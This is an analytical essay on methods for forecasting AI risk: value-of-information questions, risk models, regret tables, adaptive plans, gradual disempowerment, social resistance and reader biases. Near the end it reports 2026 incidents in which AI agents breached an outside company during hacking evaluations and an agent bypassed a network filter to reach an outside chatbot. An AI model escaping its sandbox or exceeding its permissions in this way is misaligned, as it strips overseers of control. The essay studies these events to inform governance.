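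The team scored each question by its value of information, meaning how far its answer would be expected to change someone's estimate. Let p be the present estimate of extinction and p′ the estimate after an answer. The size of the change is

p′ ln(p′/p) + (1 − p′) ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)).

The score is the average of this quantity over yes and no, weighted by each answer's probability. To make scores comparable, the team divided them by the highest score any question could get, which is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). A question then scores 0% if its answer changes nothing and 100% if its answer settles the matter.

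One superforecaster, for example, put the chance of extinction at 0.1%. The forecaster would raise that to 10% if AI systems were cutting off many people from their money, votes or freedom of movement by 2030, but gave such an event only a 0.5% chance. Since 0.5% of 10% is 0.05%, futures where the event occurred accounted for half of the forecaster's estimated extinction risk. The question scored 25%.

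On average, the superforecasters put the chance of extinction at 0.25% and the experts put it at 17%. Their ratings also differed:

| Event | Superforecasters: estimate multiplied by | Superforecasters: score | Experts: estimate multiplied by | Experts: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030, AI systems restrict many people's money, votes or movement | 13 | 3.6% | 1.9 | 1.3% |
| By 2030, experts judge that an extinction-level pathogen will soon be feasible and cheap | 1.9 | 1.4% | 0.8 | 0.2% |
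| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI system because it seeks power | 2.4 | 1.6% | 1.4 | 3.0% |
| By 2070, no aligned AI with general abilities exists | 0.8 | 0.4% | 1.5 | 14.7% |

The last event would reassure the superforecasters but alarm the experts. McCaslin and colleagues suggest the superforecasters took it as a sign that nobody had built such a system. People should therefore check that they agree on what an event would mean before using it as a warning sign.

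The superforecasters also rated popular questions from forecasting websites. Among questions about 2030, those from the interviews scored nine times as high on average as the popular ones, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The comparison gives the new method some advantage, because nobody had written the popular questions to be informative in this sense. The ranking within the new set is much less reliable, because no difference between individual questions was statistically significant and the high average for the first event in the table came mostly from the superforecaster in the example.

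Seven superforecasters also gave estimates for all 16 combinations of four highly rated events. Their estimate would rise to about 11 times its earlier level if all four events happened, and fall by about 70% if none did. Asking about combinations accounts for dependence between the events, so that two warnings of the same problem aren't counted twice. It also takes a lot of work, so the team did not ask the experts for these estimates.

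In August 2024, Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened to the public the question about extinction, four of the most informative indicators, and questions that pair each indicator with extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute wants to check, as questions resolve from 2030, whether people change their estimates as much as they said they would. *CruxBench* (2026) instead uses past changes in belief. It scores how well AI models write intermediate questions by using the beliefs on a forecasting platform before and after such a question resolves. Only one branch ever occurs, so if a predicted accident does not happen, nobody sees how much it would have changed people's minds.

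*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a related study from the institute, suggests that learning the answer to one forecasting question may do little to settle disagreement. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other, and the answer to one of the best questions they found for 2030 would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap. According to the study, theoretical arguments did not persuade the sceptics, but demonstrations of dangerous abilities would.

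*All forecasting is conditional forecasting* adds that people often disagree because they divide the world differently, and that a shared list of questions can hide this. It suggests taking another person's model, filling in one's own probabilities and looking at the result. Someone could do this with Carlsmith's premises and might find that they would never have divided the problem his way.

### Two ways to model the risk from an AI system

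Regulators need to know how much harm a particular AI system could add. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue that finding this out requires both scenarios, which trace the steps from a hazard to a harm, and estimates of each scenario's likelihood and severity. Developers mostly publish tests of what their models can do. A test score may help to estimate one step, but it does not show who would attack whom or how much damage the attack would cause.

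One proposal, from Malcolm Murray and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI, starts from single attack scenarios. Suppose criminals attempt a three-step attack 200 times a year, and the steps have success rates of 50%, 40% and 50%. One attempt in ten succeeds, and if each success costs $1 million, the annual damage is $20 million. Experts then look at an AI model's test scores and judge that the model would raise each success rate to 60%. The annual damage rises to about $43 million, or about $86 million if AI also lets the criminals make twice as many attempts. In practice, the experts give ranges instead of single figures, and a computer draws from those ranges thousands of times to get a range for the damage.

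Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose a Bayesian network instead, so that regulators can see when a risk passes a limit that should trigger a response, such as a pause in deployment. The nodes cover attackers, safeguards and targets as well as the AI model's abilities. Analysts can combine expert opinion with data by treating an opinion as a number of imaginary cases. If an expert gives a step a 30% chance and the analyst counts this as three successes in ten imaginary cases, five successes in ten real cases would move the estimate to (3 + 5)/20, or 40%.

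| | Scenario-based estimation | Bayesian network for a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Starts from | One attack, divided into steps | The variables that together determine the risk |
| Mainly answers | How much harm does AI add, and at which step? | Has the risk passed the limit? |
| Links between variables | Often left out | Shown by arrows |
| Result | A range for annual damage | The probability of passing the limit |
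| Main weakness | The chosen scenarios may cover a small part of the risk | Large tables, little data and no feedback loops |

The workshop report compares the two proposals, and people who worked on each helped write it. Many participants came to favour using several models over building a single one. Two models might give different estimates of the annual damage but rank the same safeguard as more helpful than another, which may be enough for choosing between safeguards. If both models rely on the same few experts, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

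Participants also suggested that many estimates are lower bounds, because analysts model only some of the routes to harm. A lower bound above the limit shows that a system is too dangerous, but one below it does not show that the system is safe, because the missing routes could raise the total above the limit. Adding detail to a model does not necessarily help, since a detailed model with poor data can produce precise results from guesses.

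These models are also hard to check because the catastrophes they cover have not happened. Researchers can test parts of them, for instance by giving some novice hackers access to an AI model, comparing them with novices without access, and seeing whether the improvement matches what the experts assumed.

Touzet and colleagues find that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine probabilities with firm guarantees. An engineer may have to show that a reactor can survive the loss of any one pump, however unlikely. Such guarantees are hard to give for current AI models because their internal workings come from training, not from an engineer's part-by-part design. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems that people can prove safe.

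### The dispute over giving probabilities

In 2000 the IPCC published a set of emissions scenarios without probabilities. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected that policymakers would then guess the probabilities, with less knowledge than the people who wrote the scenarios. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that emissions depend on human choices, so probabilities for them could not have the same standing as those in the natural sciences. The UK government also left likelihoods out of its AI scenarios.

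Supporters of probabilities say that people cannot avoid them. A government that spends its whole budget on one danger is acting as if the others were less likely or less serious. Stating a number lets others dispute that judgement and later compare it with what happened. A number is also clearer than a phrase such as "a real possibility", which might mean 5% to one reader and 60% to another.

Critics reply that under deep uncertainty a number can hide the disagreement that matters. In Rosenberg and colleagues' study, the simple average of the two groups' estimates, 20% and 0.12%, is about 10%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds, another standard method, gives 1.7%. The choice between two reasonable formulas changes the answer about sixfold, and neither group believes either result.

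Giving a range partly settles the dispute. An official who knows only that a risk is between 0.1% and 20% can check whether the best decision is the same across that range. If it is, the official doesn't need a more exact figure. If the best decision changes at 3%, experts can concentrate on whether the risk is above or below 3%. The same approach works for choosing between plans.

### Comparing plans by regret

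Suppose a government is choosing between two plans for advanced AI. Under plan P it relies on a treaty with its main rival. Under plan Q it signs the treaty too but spends part of its effort on defences in case the treaty fails. It considers three scenarios and scores the result of each plan out of ten:

| | Treaty holds | AI progress stalls | Treaty collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan P | 10 | 6 | 0 |
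| Plan Q | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Regret for P | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Regret for Q | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Regret is the difference between a plan's score and the best score available in the same scenario. The largest regret is 5 for P and 3 for Q. In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage described the rule of choosing the plan whose largest regret is smallest. A government that followed this rule would choose Q, and it would not need to estimate how likely any scenario is.

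To compare average scores instead, let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the probabilities of the three scenarios. P has the higher expected score if

10p₁ + 6p₂ > 7p₁ + 6p₂ + 5p₃,

which simplifies to 3p₁ > 5p₃. So P is better on average if the treaty is more than 5/3 as likely to hold as to collapse. The probability that AI progress stalls has dropped out because both plans score 6 in that scenario. One adviser may put it at 10% and another at 80%, but they don't need to resolve this to choose between P and Q. They need to decide whether, if progress continues, the treaty has more than a 62.5% chance of holding.

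Judgements about how bad each outcome is still matter. If a collapse without defences were a catastrophe scored at −100 instead of 0, the treaty would have to be more than 35 times as likely to hold as to collapse for P to be better on average. Two advisers who agree on every probability could then choose different plans because they disagree about how bad a collapse would be.

Adding a third plan can also change how the rule of smallest maximum regret ranks the first two. Suppose someone suggests a plan, R, that scores 14 if the treaty holds (on a longer scale) and 0 in the other two scenarios. The best score in the first scenario is now 14, so Q's largest regret rises to 7. P's stays at 5, and R's is 6. The rule now favours P over Q, although nobody wants R and the scores of P and Q haven't changed. The result also depends on which scenarios are in the table, since a far-fetched scenario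 counts as much as a likely one. A regret table is therefore better for seeing where a plan could go wrong than for making the final choice.

### Testing a plan in thousands of futures

Robust decision making extends this idea from three scenarios to thousands. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND set it out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts start with a plan that people are seriously considering. They list the uncertain factors and a range for each, then use a computer model to simulate the plan under many combinations of values. They look for conditions shared by the cases in which the plan fails, change the plan to deal with them, and test it again. The aim is a robust plan, which performs acceptably in many scenarios even if it is best in none.

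Finding what the failures have in common is called scenario discovery. Suppose plan Q fails in 120 of 1,000 simulated futures. A search program finds 100 futures in which the rival is less than six months behind and inspectors find fewer than 80% of its chips. The plan fails in 90 of those 100 futures, which account for 75% of all its failures. The planner can build a scenario around these two conditions because the plan usually fails under them, whereas a planner choosing two axes for a grid might pick conditions that look interesting in advance.

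As with counts of scenarios or games, 120 failures in 1,000 futures do not mean a 12% chance of failure, because some futures may be far more likely than others. To decide whether to pay for a better plan, the government still has to judge roughly how likely the two dangerous conditions are, but it no longer needs probabilities for the other factors.

RAND researchers used this method with a water agency in the dry region east of Los Angeles. They found that the agency's long-term plan did badly mainly when three things happened together: the climate became drier, less rain reached the groundwater, and climate change reduced imported supplies more than expected. They then tested versions of the plan in which the agency would invest more if supplies began to run short.

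A critic can object that choosing the ranges involves unstated judgments about probability. If the analysts let the rival's delay vary only from three to twelve months, they have treated a delay of one month as impossible. A wider range will include more failures, and some plans may then look hopeless because of futures that hardly anyone finds plausible. Analysts should at least report how their conclusions change when they widen the ranges.

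A further problem for AI is that no well-tested model links a government's choices to their results. A rough model can still support some comparisons. In the fault tree for the pause case, for example, halving the chance that no outside body can stop a deployment reduces the total probability at least as much as halving the leader's chance of going ahead, whatever probabilities the analyst puts in the tree.

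### Plans that change when a signpost appears

A government may not have to commit permanently to one plan. In an adaptive plan, planners decide now what they will do first, what they will watch for, and what they will change if they see it. A signpost is an observation that shows which path is under way.

The Thames Barrier, which protects London from floods, will eventually be too low if the sea keeps rising, but nobody knows how fast it will rise. The Thames Estuary 2100 plan therefore sets out several possible sequences of improvements, and officials monitor ten indicators, including the sea level and the condition of the existing defences. A new barrier would take many years to plan and build, so officials have to decide on one well before the old one becomes inadequate. If the sea rises faster than expected, they can make that decision earlier.

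In the treaty example, suppose the government thinks the treaty is as likely to hold as to collapse, and it chooses by expected score. It should then choose Q. But it could first ask for a trial inspection of the rival's data centres. Suppose the trial would succeed 80% of the time if the treaty is going to hold, and 30% of the time if it is going to collapse. After a success, the treaty is 80/30, or about 2.7, times as likely to hold as to collapse. That is more than 5/3, so the government should switch to P. After a failure, it should keep to Q.

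If the trial were less informative, with success rates of 60% and 40%, a success would make the treaty only 1.5 times as likely to hold as to collapse. The government would be more hopeful but should still choose Q, so the trial would be useless for this decision. So a question can score well on the institute's measure because its answer would change people's beliefs, but still be a poor signpost.

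Waiting for evidence can also remove the benefit of acting on it. Suppose that by the time the inspectors report, plan P's score if the treaty holds has fallen from 10 to 8 because it is too late to get the plan's full advantage. P would then be only one point better than Q if the treaty holds and five points worse if it collapses. A success that makes the treaty 2.7 times as likely to hold would no longer justify switching. For AI, where important changes may take only months, a signpost that appears a year late may be useless.

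People also have to notice when the analysis behind a plan is out of date. The workshop report recommends listing the assumptions behind each risk model, with the evidence for them, and reviewing the model when something important changes. The release of a much more capable AI system, a new kind of attack or a surprising test result would each justify a review. If officials review the model only on a yearly schedule, they may miss a rapid change or waste effort when little has happened.

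Even a timely signpost changes nothing if nobody acts on it. A government that has staked its reputation on a treaty may find reasons to dismiss a failed inspection. Dismissing one is harder if the plan states in advance what counts as a failure, what happens next and who decides. Officials can still abandon the plan, and they are most likely to want to when following it would be expensive.

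## Social responses that slow, reverse or redirect a path

People outside government can also respond to a warning sign. Workers strike, voters punish politicians, customers leave and company staff resign, and any of these can alter the path a scenario describes. Such responses matter especially for accounts of slow harm, because people have years to react.

### Two accounts of gradual harm

*Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a conference version of *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that people could permanently lose control of their future without any AI system seizing power. People influence the economy and the state through what they buy and how they vote, but also because institutions need them. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes and its soldiers' obedience has a reason to keep them fairly content, even without elections. If AI systems did most of the work,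 that reason would weaken.

On this account, losses in one area lead to losses in others, even if nobody intends this and nothing breaks down. Suppose companies replace most of their staff with AI systems. Households then have less to spend, so companies have less reason to make what households want. The owners of the AI systems have more to spend, including on news media and lobbying. Politicians, who now depend on those owners for tax revenue, pass laws that suit the owners, and the media present the change as normal. Further automation then meets less opposition.

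In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) describes an "accumulative" hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until one further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Her illustration is set in 2040. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have left people unsure what to believe. Criminals break into household devices, governments watch their citizens closely, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets, already unstable because of AI, crash, and people riot. Distrust hinders efforts to restore order, and AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start to fail. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

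A healthy society might recover from the same attack in a few weeks. The society in Kasirzadeh's story cannot, because the earlier harms have removed what it would need to do so, such as public trust, stable markets and cooperation between countries.

Chin classes both accounts as gradual loss of control. He defines it, as Kasirzadeh does, by an accumulation of disruptions and a critical event. But his flowchart follows Kulveit and colleagues, with capable AI coming into wide use, people losing their jobs, and eventually being unable to afford their basic needs. The difference matters for prevention because stronger power grids might stop the collapse in Kasirzadeh's story but would not help people who had slowly lost their income and influence.

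Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, calls dangers like these structural, because they come from the way AI interacts with incentives, institutions and the balance of power. He distinguishes three kinds. In the first, a social condition makes AI more dangerous, as when a race leads a company to release an untested system. In the second, an AI system changes society, as social media algorithms may have done by steering users towards more extreme content. The third is a harmful feedback loop, in which each change provokes the next. Kilian's historical example is unrestricted submarine warfare, which all sides had considered unthinkable until Germany used it in the First World War and led the others to do the same.

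He admits that each of the first two kinds leads to the other, which makes it hard to say which comes first. Knowing where the loop is easiest to break may be more useful for preventing the harm than knowing which kind started it.

### Do these accounts leave out restraint?

In August 2026 Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences criticised both accounts in *Why do we need social singularity?* He objects that they contain only positive feedback, which reinforces a change, and no negative feedback, which restrains it. Jedlička thinks societies have often restrained disruptive technologies, and that it is implausible for people to slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition.

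This criticism is too strong as a description of Kasirzadeh's paper. Her graph of rising risk zigzags to allow for local recoveries. In one of her examples, citizens resist surveillance, although governments respond with more of it. In the 2040 story, people propose a universal basic income, but political constraints and companies' opposition to the necessary taxes prevent it from working well. She also asks how to recognise the point at which negative feedback can no longer contain a crisis. Her account therefore includes restraint, but it always fails, and the criticism is fair to the extent that she does not explain why it should fail every time over fifteen years.

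The criticism is less fair to Kulveit and colleagues, because their main argument explains why restraint would weaken. Strikes work when employers need the strikers. Soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd can bring down a government only if it has no other way to use force. Kulveit and colleagues have not overlooked the possibility of a revolt. Jedlička may disagree with their expectation that security forces equipped with AI would contain one, but he acknowledges that they consider it.

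Their argument works best for late resistance, when institutions no longer need people. It doesn't explain why early resistance would fail, while workers and voters still have plenty of leverage. A defender could answer that the early steps rarely look harmful, and that people seldom protest against something that seems helpful every time they use it. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, describe a chatbot that repeatedly reassures its users and builds up a profile of each one. It might gradually weaken their independent judgement without causing any single event that anyone would report.

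The disagreement is therefore largely about timing. Resistance can stop gradual disempowerment if it grows before people lose the leverage that makes it effective.

### What could turn people for or against AI

Jedlička's first mechanism is interpretation. People act on what they believe AI is doing, which may differ from what it does. If a company lays off staff because of bad business decisions but the public blames AI, the anger may still lead to restrictions on AI. Kilian recounts how, in May 2023, a US Air Force colonel described a simulation in which a drone attacked its own operator. News of a rogue military AI spread widely and alarmed people as a real event would have, but the next day the Air Force explained that the story was only a thought experiment.

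Beliefs have more effect when people organise around them. Jedlička points to the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm labourers destroyed threshing machines. He concedes that such revolts often had little lasting direct effect. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, whose *Captain Swing* (1969) he cites, thought the farm labourers did better than the Luddites because many farmers were slow to bring the machines back. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and won contract rules on the use of AI. The studios still needed writers at the time, so the case fits Kulveit and colleagues' argument as well as Jedlička's.

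Opposition to AI also prompts its supporters to organise. Jedlička expects that people whose income depends on AI could form a bloc of "AI-loyalists" against those it has harmed. The loyalists would have more money, but their opponents might include many skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the workers displaced by earlier machines.

Lock-in can help those who resist a path as well as those who promote it. Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a dispute between railways over the distance between the rails, and later lines had to fit that decision. An early rule about AI could similarly shape what companies build for decades. Reliance on AI can become entrenched in the same way. A hospital that has dismissed its clerks and thrown out its paper records cannot easily return to the old system. Because path dependence favours whoever acts first, the timing of resistance is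 again important.

Political regimes may also take different paths. The European Union has binding rules and relatively strong social protection, the Chinese government tightly controls its companies, and the United States has relied more on voluntary measures. Jedlička therefore doubts that disempowerment would be global. However, if Allan Dafoe is right about competition, cautious countries would eventually have to follow the others, and the differences between them would only delay global disempowerment.

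The last two mechanisms come from psychology. People become attached to machines that respond to them. Jedlička cites a 2026 experiment by Nozawa and colleagues in which children bonded within days with robots that could not speak, and drew comfort from them while separated from their mothers. People also resist when they feel that something is limiting their freedom, which psychologists call reactance. A household robot that supervises children could produce attachment in one family and rebellion in another.

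These examples make it plausible that the path will branch, but they don't make it plausible that it will turn towards restraint. Several of the mechanisms work in both directions, so almost any reaction would fit them. Jedlička accepts that the outcomes are indeterminate and that he has not turned the mechanisms into a procedure for building scenarios. He also allows that events could follow a gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupts it. His critique gives scenario writers good reason to include resistance, but they still need to estimate how strong it would be and how soon it would come.

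### A small model of delayed resistance

Kasirzadeh calls for simulations to study how such feedbacks interact. Pilditch's *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) lists some of the parts a simulation would need, including accelerating feedback, stabilising feedback and time lags. Lags matter because they can lead people to overcorrect. For example, someone using a slow shower turns the tap further while the water is still cold, and by the time the heat arrives they have turned it too far.

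Suppose reliance on AI means the share of a country's important decisions that people leave to AI systems. It starts at 10% and would rise by five percentage points a year without opposition. People begin to object once it passes 20%, but they need three years to organise, win elections and pass laws. Then

reliance next year = reliance this year + 5 − *s* × (reliance three years ago − 20),

where *s* is the strength of the resistance. The last term applies only if reliance three years ago was above 20%. All the numbers are invented.

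In year 6 reliance is 40%, and three years earlier it was 25%, five points above the level at which people object. If *s* is 0.3, resistance removes 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 points, so reliance in year 7 is 40 + 5 − 1.5 = 43.5%. Repeating the calculation gives these results:

| Strength of resistance | Year 6 | Year 9 | Year 12 | Year 15 | Year 18 | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 55% | 70% | 85% | 100% | Continued growth |
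| 0.1 | 40% | 52% | 60% | 64% | 67% | Plateau just below 70% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 46% | 40% | 33% | 32% | Reversal |

The three paths are identical for six years. In year 7 they stand at 45%, 44.5% and 43.5%, differences that a survey could barely detect. An analyst who extrapolated the early trend would be right in the first case and badly wrong in the third. To do better, the analyst would need evidence about the resistance, such as union membership, court cases or the views of candidates likely to win office.

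The reversal is only partial, because people find less to object to as reliance falls, and their resistance weakens. Reliance eventually settles at about 37%, so even fairly strong opposition leaves the country relying on AI much more than it did at the start.

So far, resistance has worked equally well at any level of reliance, an assumption Kulveit and colleagues would dispute. Suppose instead that it stops working once reliance passes 50%, because strikes and votes no longer have enough effect. Weak resistance then fails, since reliance passes 50% in year 9 and keeps rising. Strong resistance still succeeds, because reliance peaks at 46%. But if people need four years instead of three to organise strong resistance, reliance reaches 50.5% in year 9 and keeps rising. Without the cut-off, it would have peaked at 51% and then fallen.

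In this model, a delay of one year changes the outcome. In reality leverage would probably fade gradually, which would make the outcome less sensitive to such a delay. The model also assumes that adoption adds the same amount every year and that supporters of AI never organise. The model can't establish which ending is likely, but it shows that Jedlička could agree with Kulveit and colleagues on almost everything and still expect the opposite outcome if they disagreed slightly about how quickly people organise or how long people keep their leverage.

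### The pauses and politics of 2026

Events in 2026 offer a partial test. In July, during an evaluation of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had also breached outside organisations during tests, reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

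In another incident on 20 September, an OpenAI agent bypassed a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The company then halted other training of its most capable models that involved tool use, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026). *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) adds that OpenAI had dropped plans to release its next model in October.

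Some state and local politicians also acted. New York's RAISE Act, which regulates the developers of the most powerful models, takes effect in January 2027. On 5 October, the New York City Council held a hearing on AI risks, and the witnesses included people who had recently left jobs at AI companies.

Other decisions went the opposite way. In February Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. On 29 September President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*). The same day he and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is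 voluntary.

These events are evidence against any account in which nothing ever restrains AI development. Developers stopped valuable work within weeks of an incident, far sooner than the three years in the model. Anthropic also dropped its pledge in February and paused some training a few months later, which shows that a formal commitment is a poor guide to behaviour.

The events provide much less evidence about gradual disempowerment. Each pause followed an incident with a date, a known cause and, in some cases, a victim who could complain. A slow transfer of decisions to AI systems has none of these, so a quick response to a break-in does not show that people would respond quickly to a loss of influence. The pauses are also weak evidence for the mass movements that Jedlička expects, because the companies themselves chose to pause, although fear of public anger may have influenced them.

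A pause can even increase reliance on AI in the long run, because customers may trust AI systems with more decisions if the pause makes them safer. In the model, such a pause would lower reliance for a year and then speed up its growth. To learn about the longer path, researchers would have to measure reliance itself. For example, they could check whether, three years after a serious AI failure, organisations still leave fewer decisions to AI than similar organisations that had no such failure.

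### Scenarios that change their own outcome

People can respond to a prediction before anything has happened. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described how a rumour that a sound bank is about to fail can make its customers withdraw their money, which causes the bank to fail. He called this a self-fulfilling prophecy. A self-defeating prophecy leads people to prevent what it predicts.

Computer predictions can have similar effects. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) describes algorithms that predict house prices. Buyers and sellers use these predictions, which influences prices, and the algorithms then use those prices to make new predictions. Researchers call this "performative prediction".

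A scenario about AI could help bring about what it describes or help prevent it. A story in which China is about to overtake the United States might persuade American officials to speed up, which would give China a reason to do the same. It might also persuade both governments to negotiate. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's expectations of a technological breakthrough become powerful enough to redirect AI development, whether or not the breakthrough ever comes. He notes that the idea of a technological singularity could mobilise people to prevent one.

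Both effects distort later grading of forecasts. Suppose a disaster has an 80% chance of happening if nobody publishes a forecast, but publishing a probability *p* prompts precautions that reduce the chance to 0.8 − 0.5*p*. A forecaster who publishes 80% lowers the chance to 40%. If the forecaster does this for many separate dangers, about four in ten will happen, and the record will look badly overconfident even though every estimate was correct for a world without the forecast.

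The forecaster could instead publish a number that will still be accurate after people have reacted to it. Solving *p* = 0.8 − 0.5*p* gives about 53%. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that such a number exists under fairly general conditions. The 53% forecast would score well for accuracy, but it would prompt fewer precautions than the 80% forecast and leave the chance of disaster 13 percentage points higher, so a forecaster who wants to prevent the disaster may have to accept looking wrong.

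When forecasts are self-fulfilling, more than one can be accurate. If a sound bank's customers withdraw their money whenever the published chance of failure exceeds 50%, forecasts of 0% and 100% would both come true. Both would get perfect scores, even though the 100% forecast would have caused the bank to fail.

Graders can partly correct for these effects if authors privately record, before publication, what they expect to happen if nobody reacts to the scenario. Graders can later check for influence by asking whether officials cited the scenario when they changed course or had already decided to, and whether countries where few people had read it took the same precautions.

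Authors should also say in advance what kind of response would prevent the outcome, because otherwise they can claim every disaster that does not happen as a successful warning. In the model of reliance, an author might predict that people will leave 50% of important decisions to AI by year 8 unless a law or a major labour agreement limits this. If the figure is 35% in year 8 without such a limit, the prediction was wrong.

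## How readers respond to scenarios, and how to write for them

Whether a warning leads to useful precautions depends partly on how people read it. Readers may overestimate how likely the events it describes are, or overlook dangers it leaves out. Psychologists have measured both errors in experiments about wars, floods, cars and freight rather than AI, so applying the results to AI scenarios involves some guesswork.

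### Detail makes an event seem likelier

In July 1982, 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, estimated how likely certain events were in 1983. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, describe how they gave one group an outcome alone and the other group the same outcome with a possible cause. They ran a similar test with 245 students. The average estimates (geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers) were as follows:

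| Participants | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations: 0.14% | The Soviet Union invades Poland, and the two countries suspend relations: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | American oil consumption falls by 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and consumption falls by 30%: 0.36% |
| Students | A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people: 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people: 3.1% |

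An invasion and a suspension together cannot be likelier than a suspension, but the forecasters rated the pair more than three times as likely.

Each forecaster saw only one version, so the mention of Poland may have reminded one group of a real danger that the other had overlooked. In that case, the low estimate was the mistake. Other tests avoid this problem by showing both statements to the same person. Tversky and Kahneman asked students whether a man chosen at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The second cannot be more probable, but 58% chose it. For another group, the question paired one man's heart attack with a different man's age, and only 29% made the same mistake. The causal link between age and heart attacks therefore seems to account for much of the error.

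Giving a cause makes an event seem more likely, especially if readers would not have thought of the cause themselves. In another test, students ranked the likelihood of conclusions the police might reach about a businessman under investigation. When one possible conclusion was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it as more likely than that he was a drug addict, compared with 50% when it said he had killed the employee to stop him from talking to the police. Scenario authors look for causes of this kind because a surprising but reasonable link makes a scenario worth reading.

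Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome was feasible, but warned against relying on them to judge probabilities. When two outcomes are equally probable, people tend to think that one needing a series of likely steps, such as a plan's success, is more probable than one that could happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure. Robust outcomes are often ones that could happen in many unlikely ways. Someone who reads one detailed path to a catastrophe may therefore overestimate the probability of that path and still underestimate the probability of the catastrophe.

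### Readers forget the missing branches

*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) studied how people respond when a diagram leaves out some of the routes to a failure. Participants saw a tree of reasons a car might not start, with branches such as the battery, the fuel system and vandalism, and a last branch for all other problems. They estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch. Some participants saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism.

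Students who saw the full tree assigned about 39% of failures to those three branches and 8% to "all other problems". Students who saw the shorter tree should therefore have assigned about 47% to "all other problems", but they assigned only 14%. They spread the rest over the branches they could see, so the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%, although the shorter tree gave no extra information about batteries. Experienced mechanics did better, but their figure for other problems still rose by only about half as much as it should have.

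Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, found that the main reason is that people fail to think of causes that are not in front of them. Ambiguous categories make the problem worse, because people can count an omitted cause under a remaining branch.

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged a branch more important when it was presented as two. An author who divides misalignment into four routes but lists misuse as a single route may therefore make misalignment look more dangerous without giving any evidence that it is. Adding detail to the tree had only small effects, unlike in the forecasting experiment, possibly because people dividing 100 failures among branches had to lower one figure to raise another, while the forecasters judged each event separately.

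### When every branch has a story

Describing several futures in detail can lead people to overestimate their combined probability. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the political psychologist Philip Tetlock describes exercises in which experts worked through scenarios for the future of various countries, such as Canada staying together or breaking up. Each future seemed likelier once the experts had imagined how it could come about, so the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive futures added up to more than 100%. Experts who drew on many different ideas were the most susceptible to this, although they were otherwise the better forecasters.

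Suppose a reader thinks the board in the invented case has a 30% chance of pausing and a 70% chance of carrying on. A detailed story about a pause raises the first estimate to 45%, and an equally detailed story about carrying on raises the second to 80%. The two now total 125%. Dividing both by 1.25 brings the total back to 100%, but the resulting estimates of 36% and 64% still differ from the original ones, even though the reader has learned no new facts.

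In *Multiple Scenario Development*, Schoemaker (1993) found that MBA students gave wider ranges around their estimates after using scenarios. The students were estimating quantities connected with a business problem of their choice, such as a company's market share. The wider ranges were probably an improvement, because people's ranges are usually too narrow. Schoemaker suggested that the detail in scenarios makes unusual outcomes seem likelier, and that this bias offsets overconfidence.

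All these results could arise because people tend to judge how likely an event is by how easily they can picture it. One story makes one outcome easier to picture, at the expense of those the author left out. Several stories make several outcomes easier to picture, and whether that helps depends on the question. A manager who thinks a rival is two to four months behind may, after reading about a sudden breakthrough and a failed training run, widen that range to between zero and nine months. The wider range is fine, but if the same manager has to give separate probabilities to "under two months", "two to four months" and "over four months", all three may go up and add up to more than 100%.

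### Experts judging real investments

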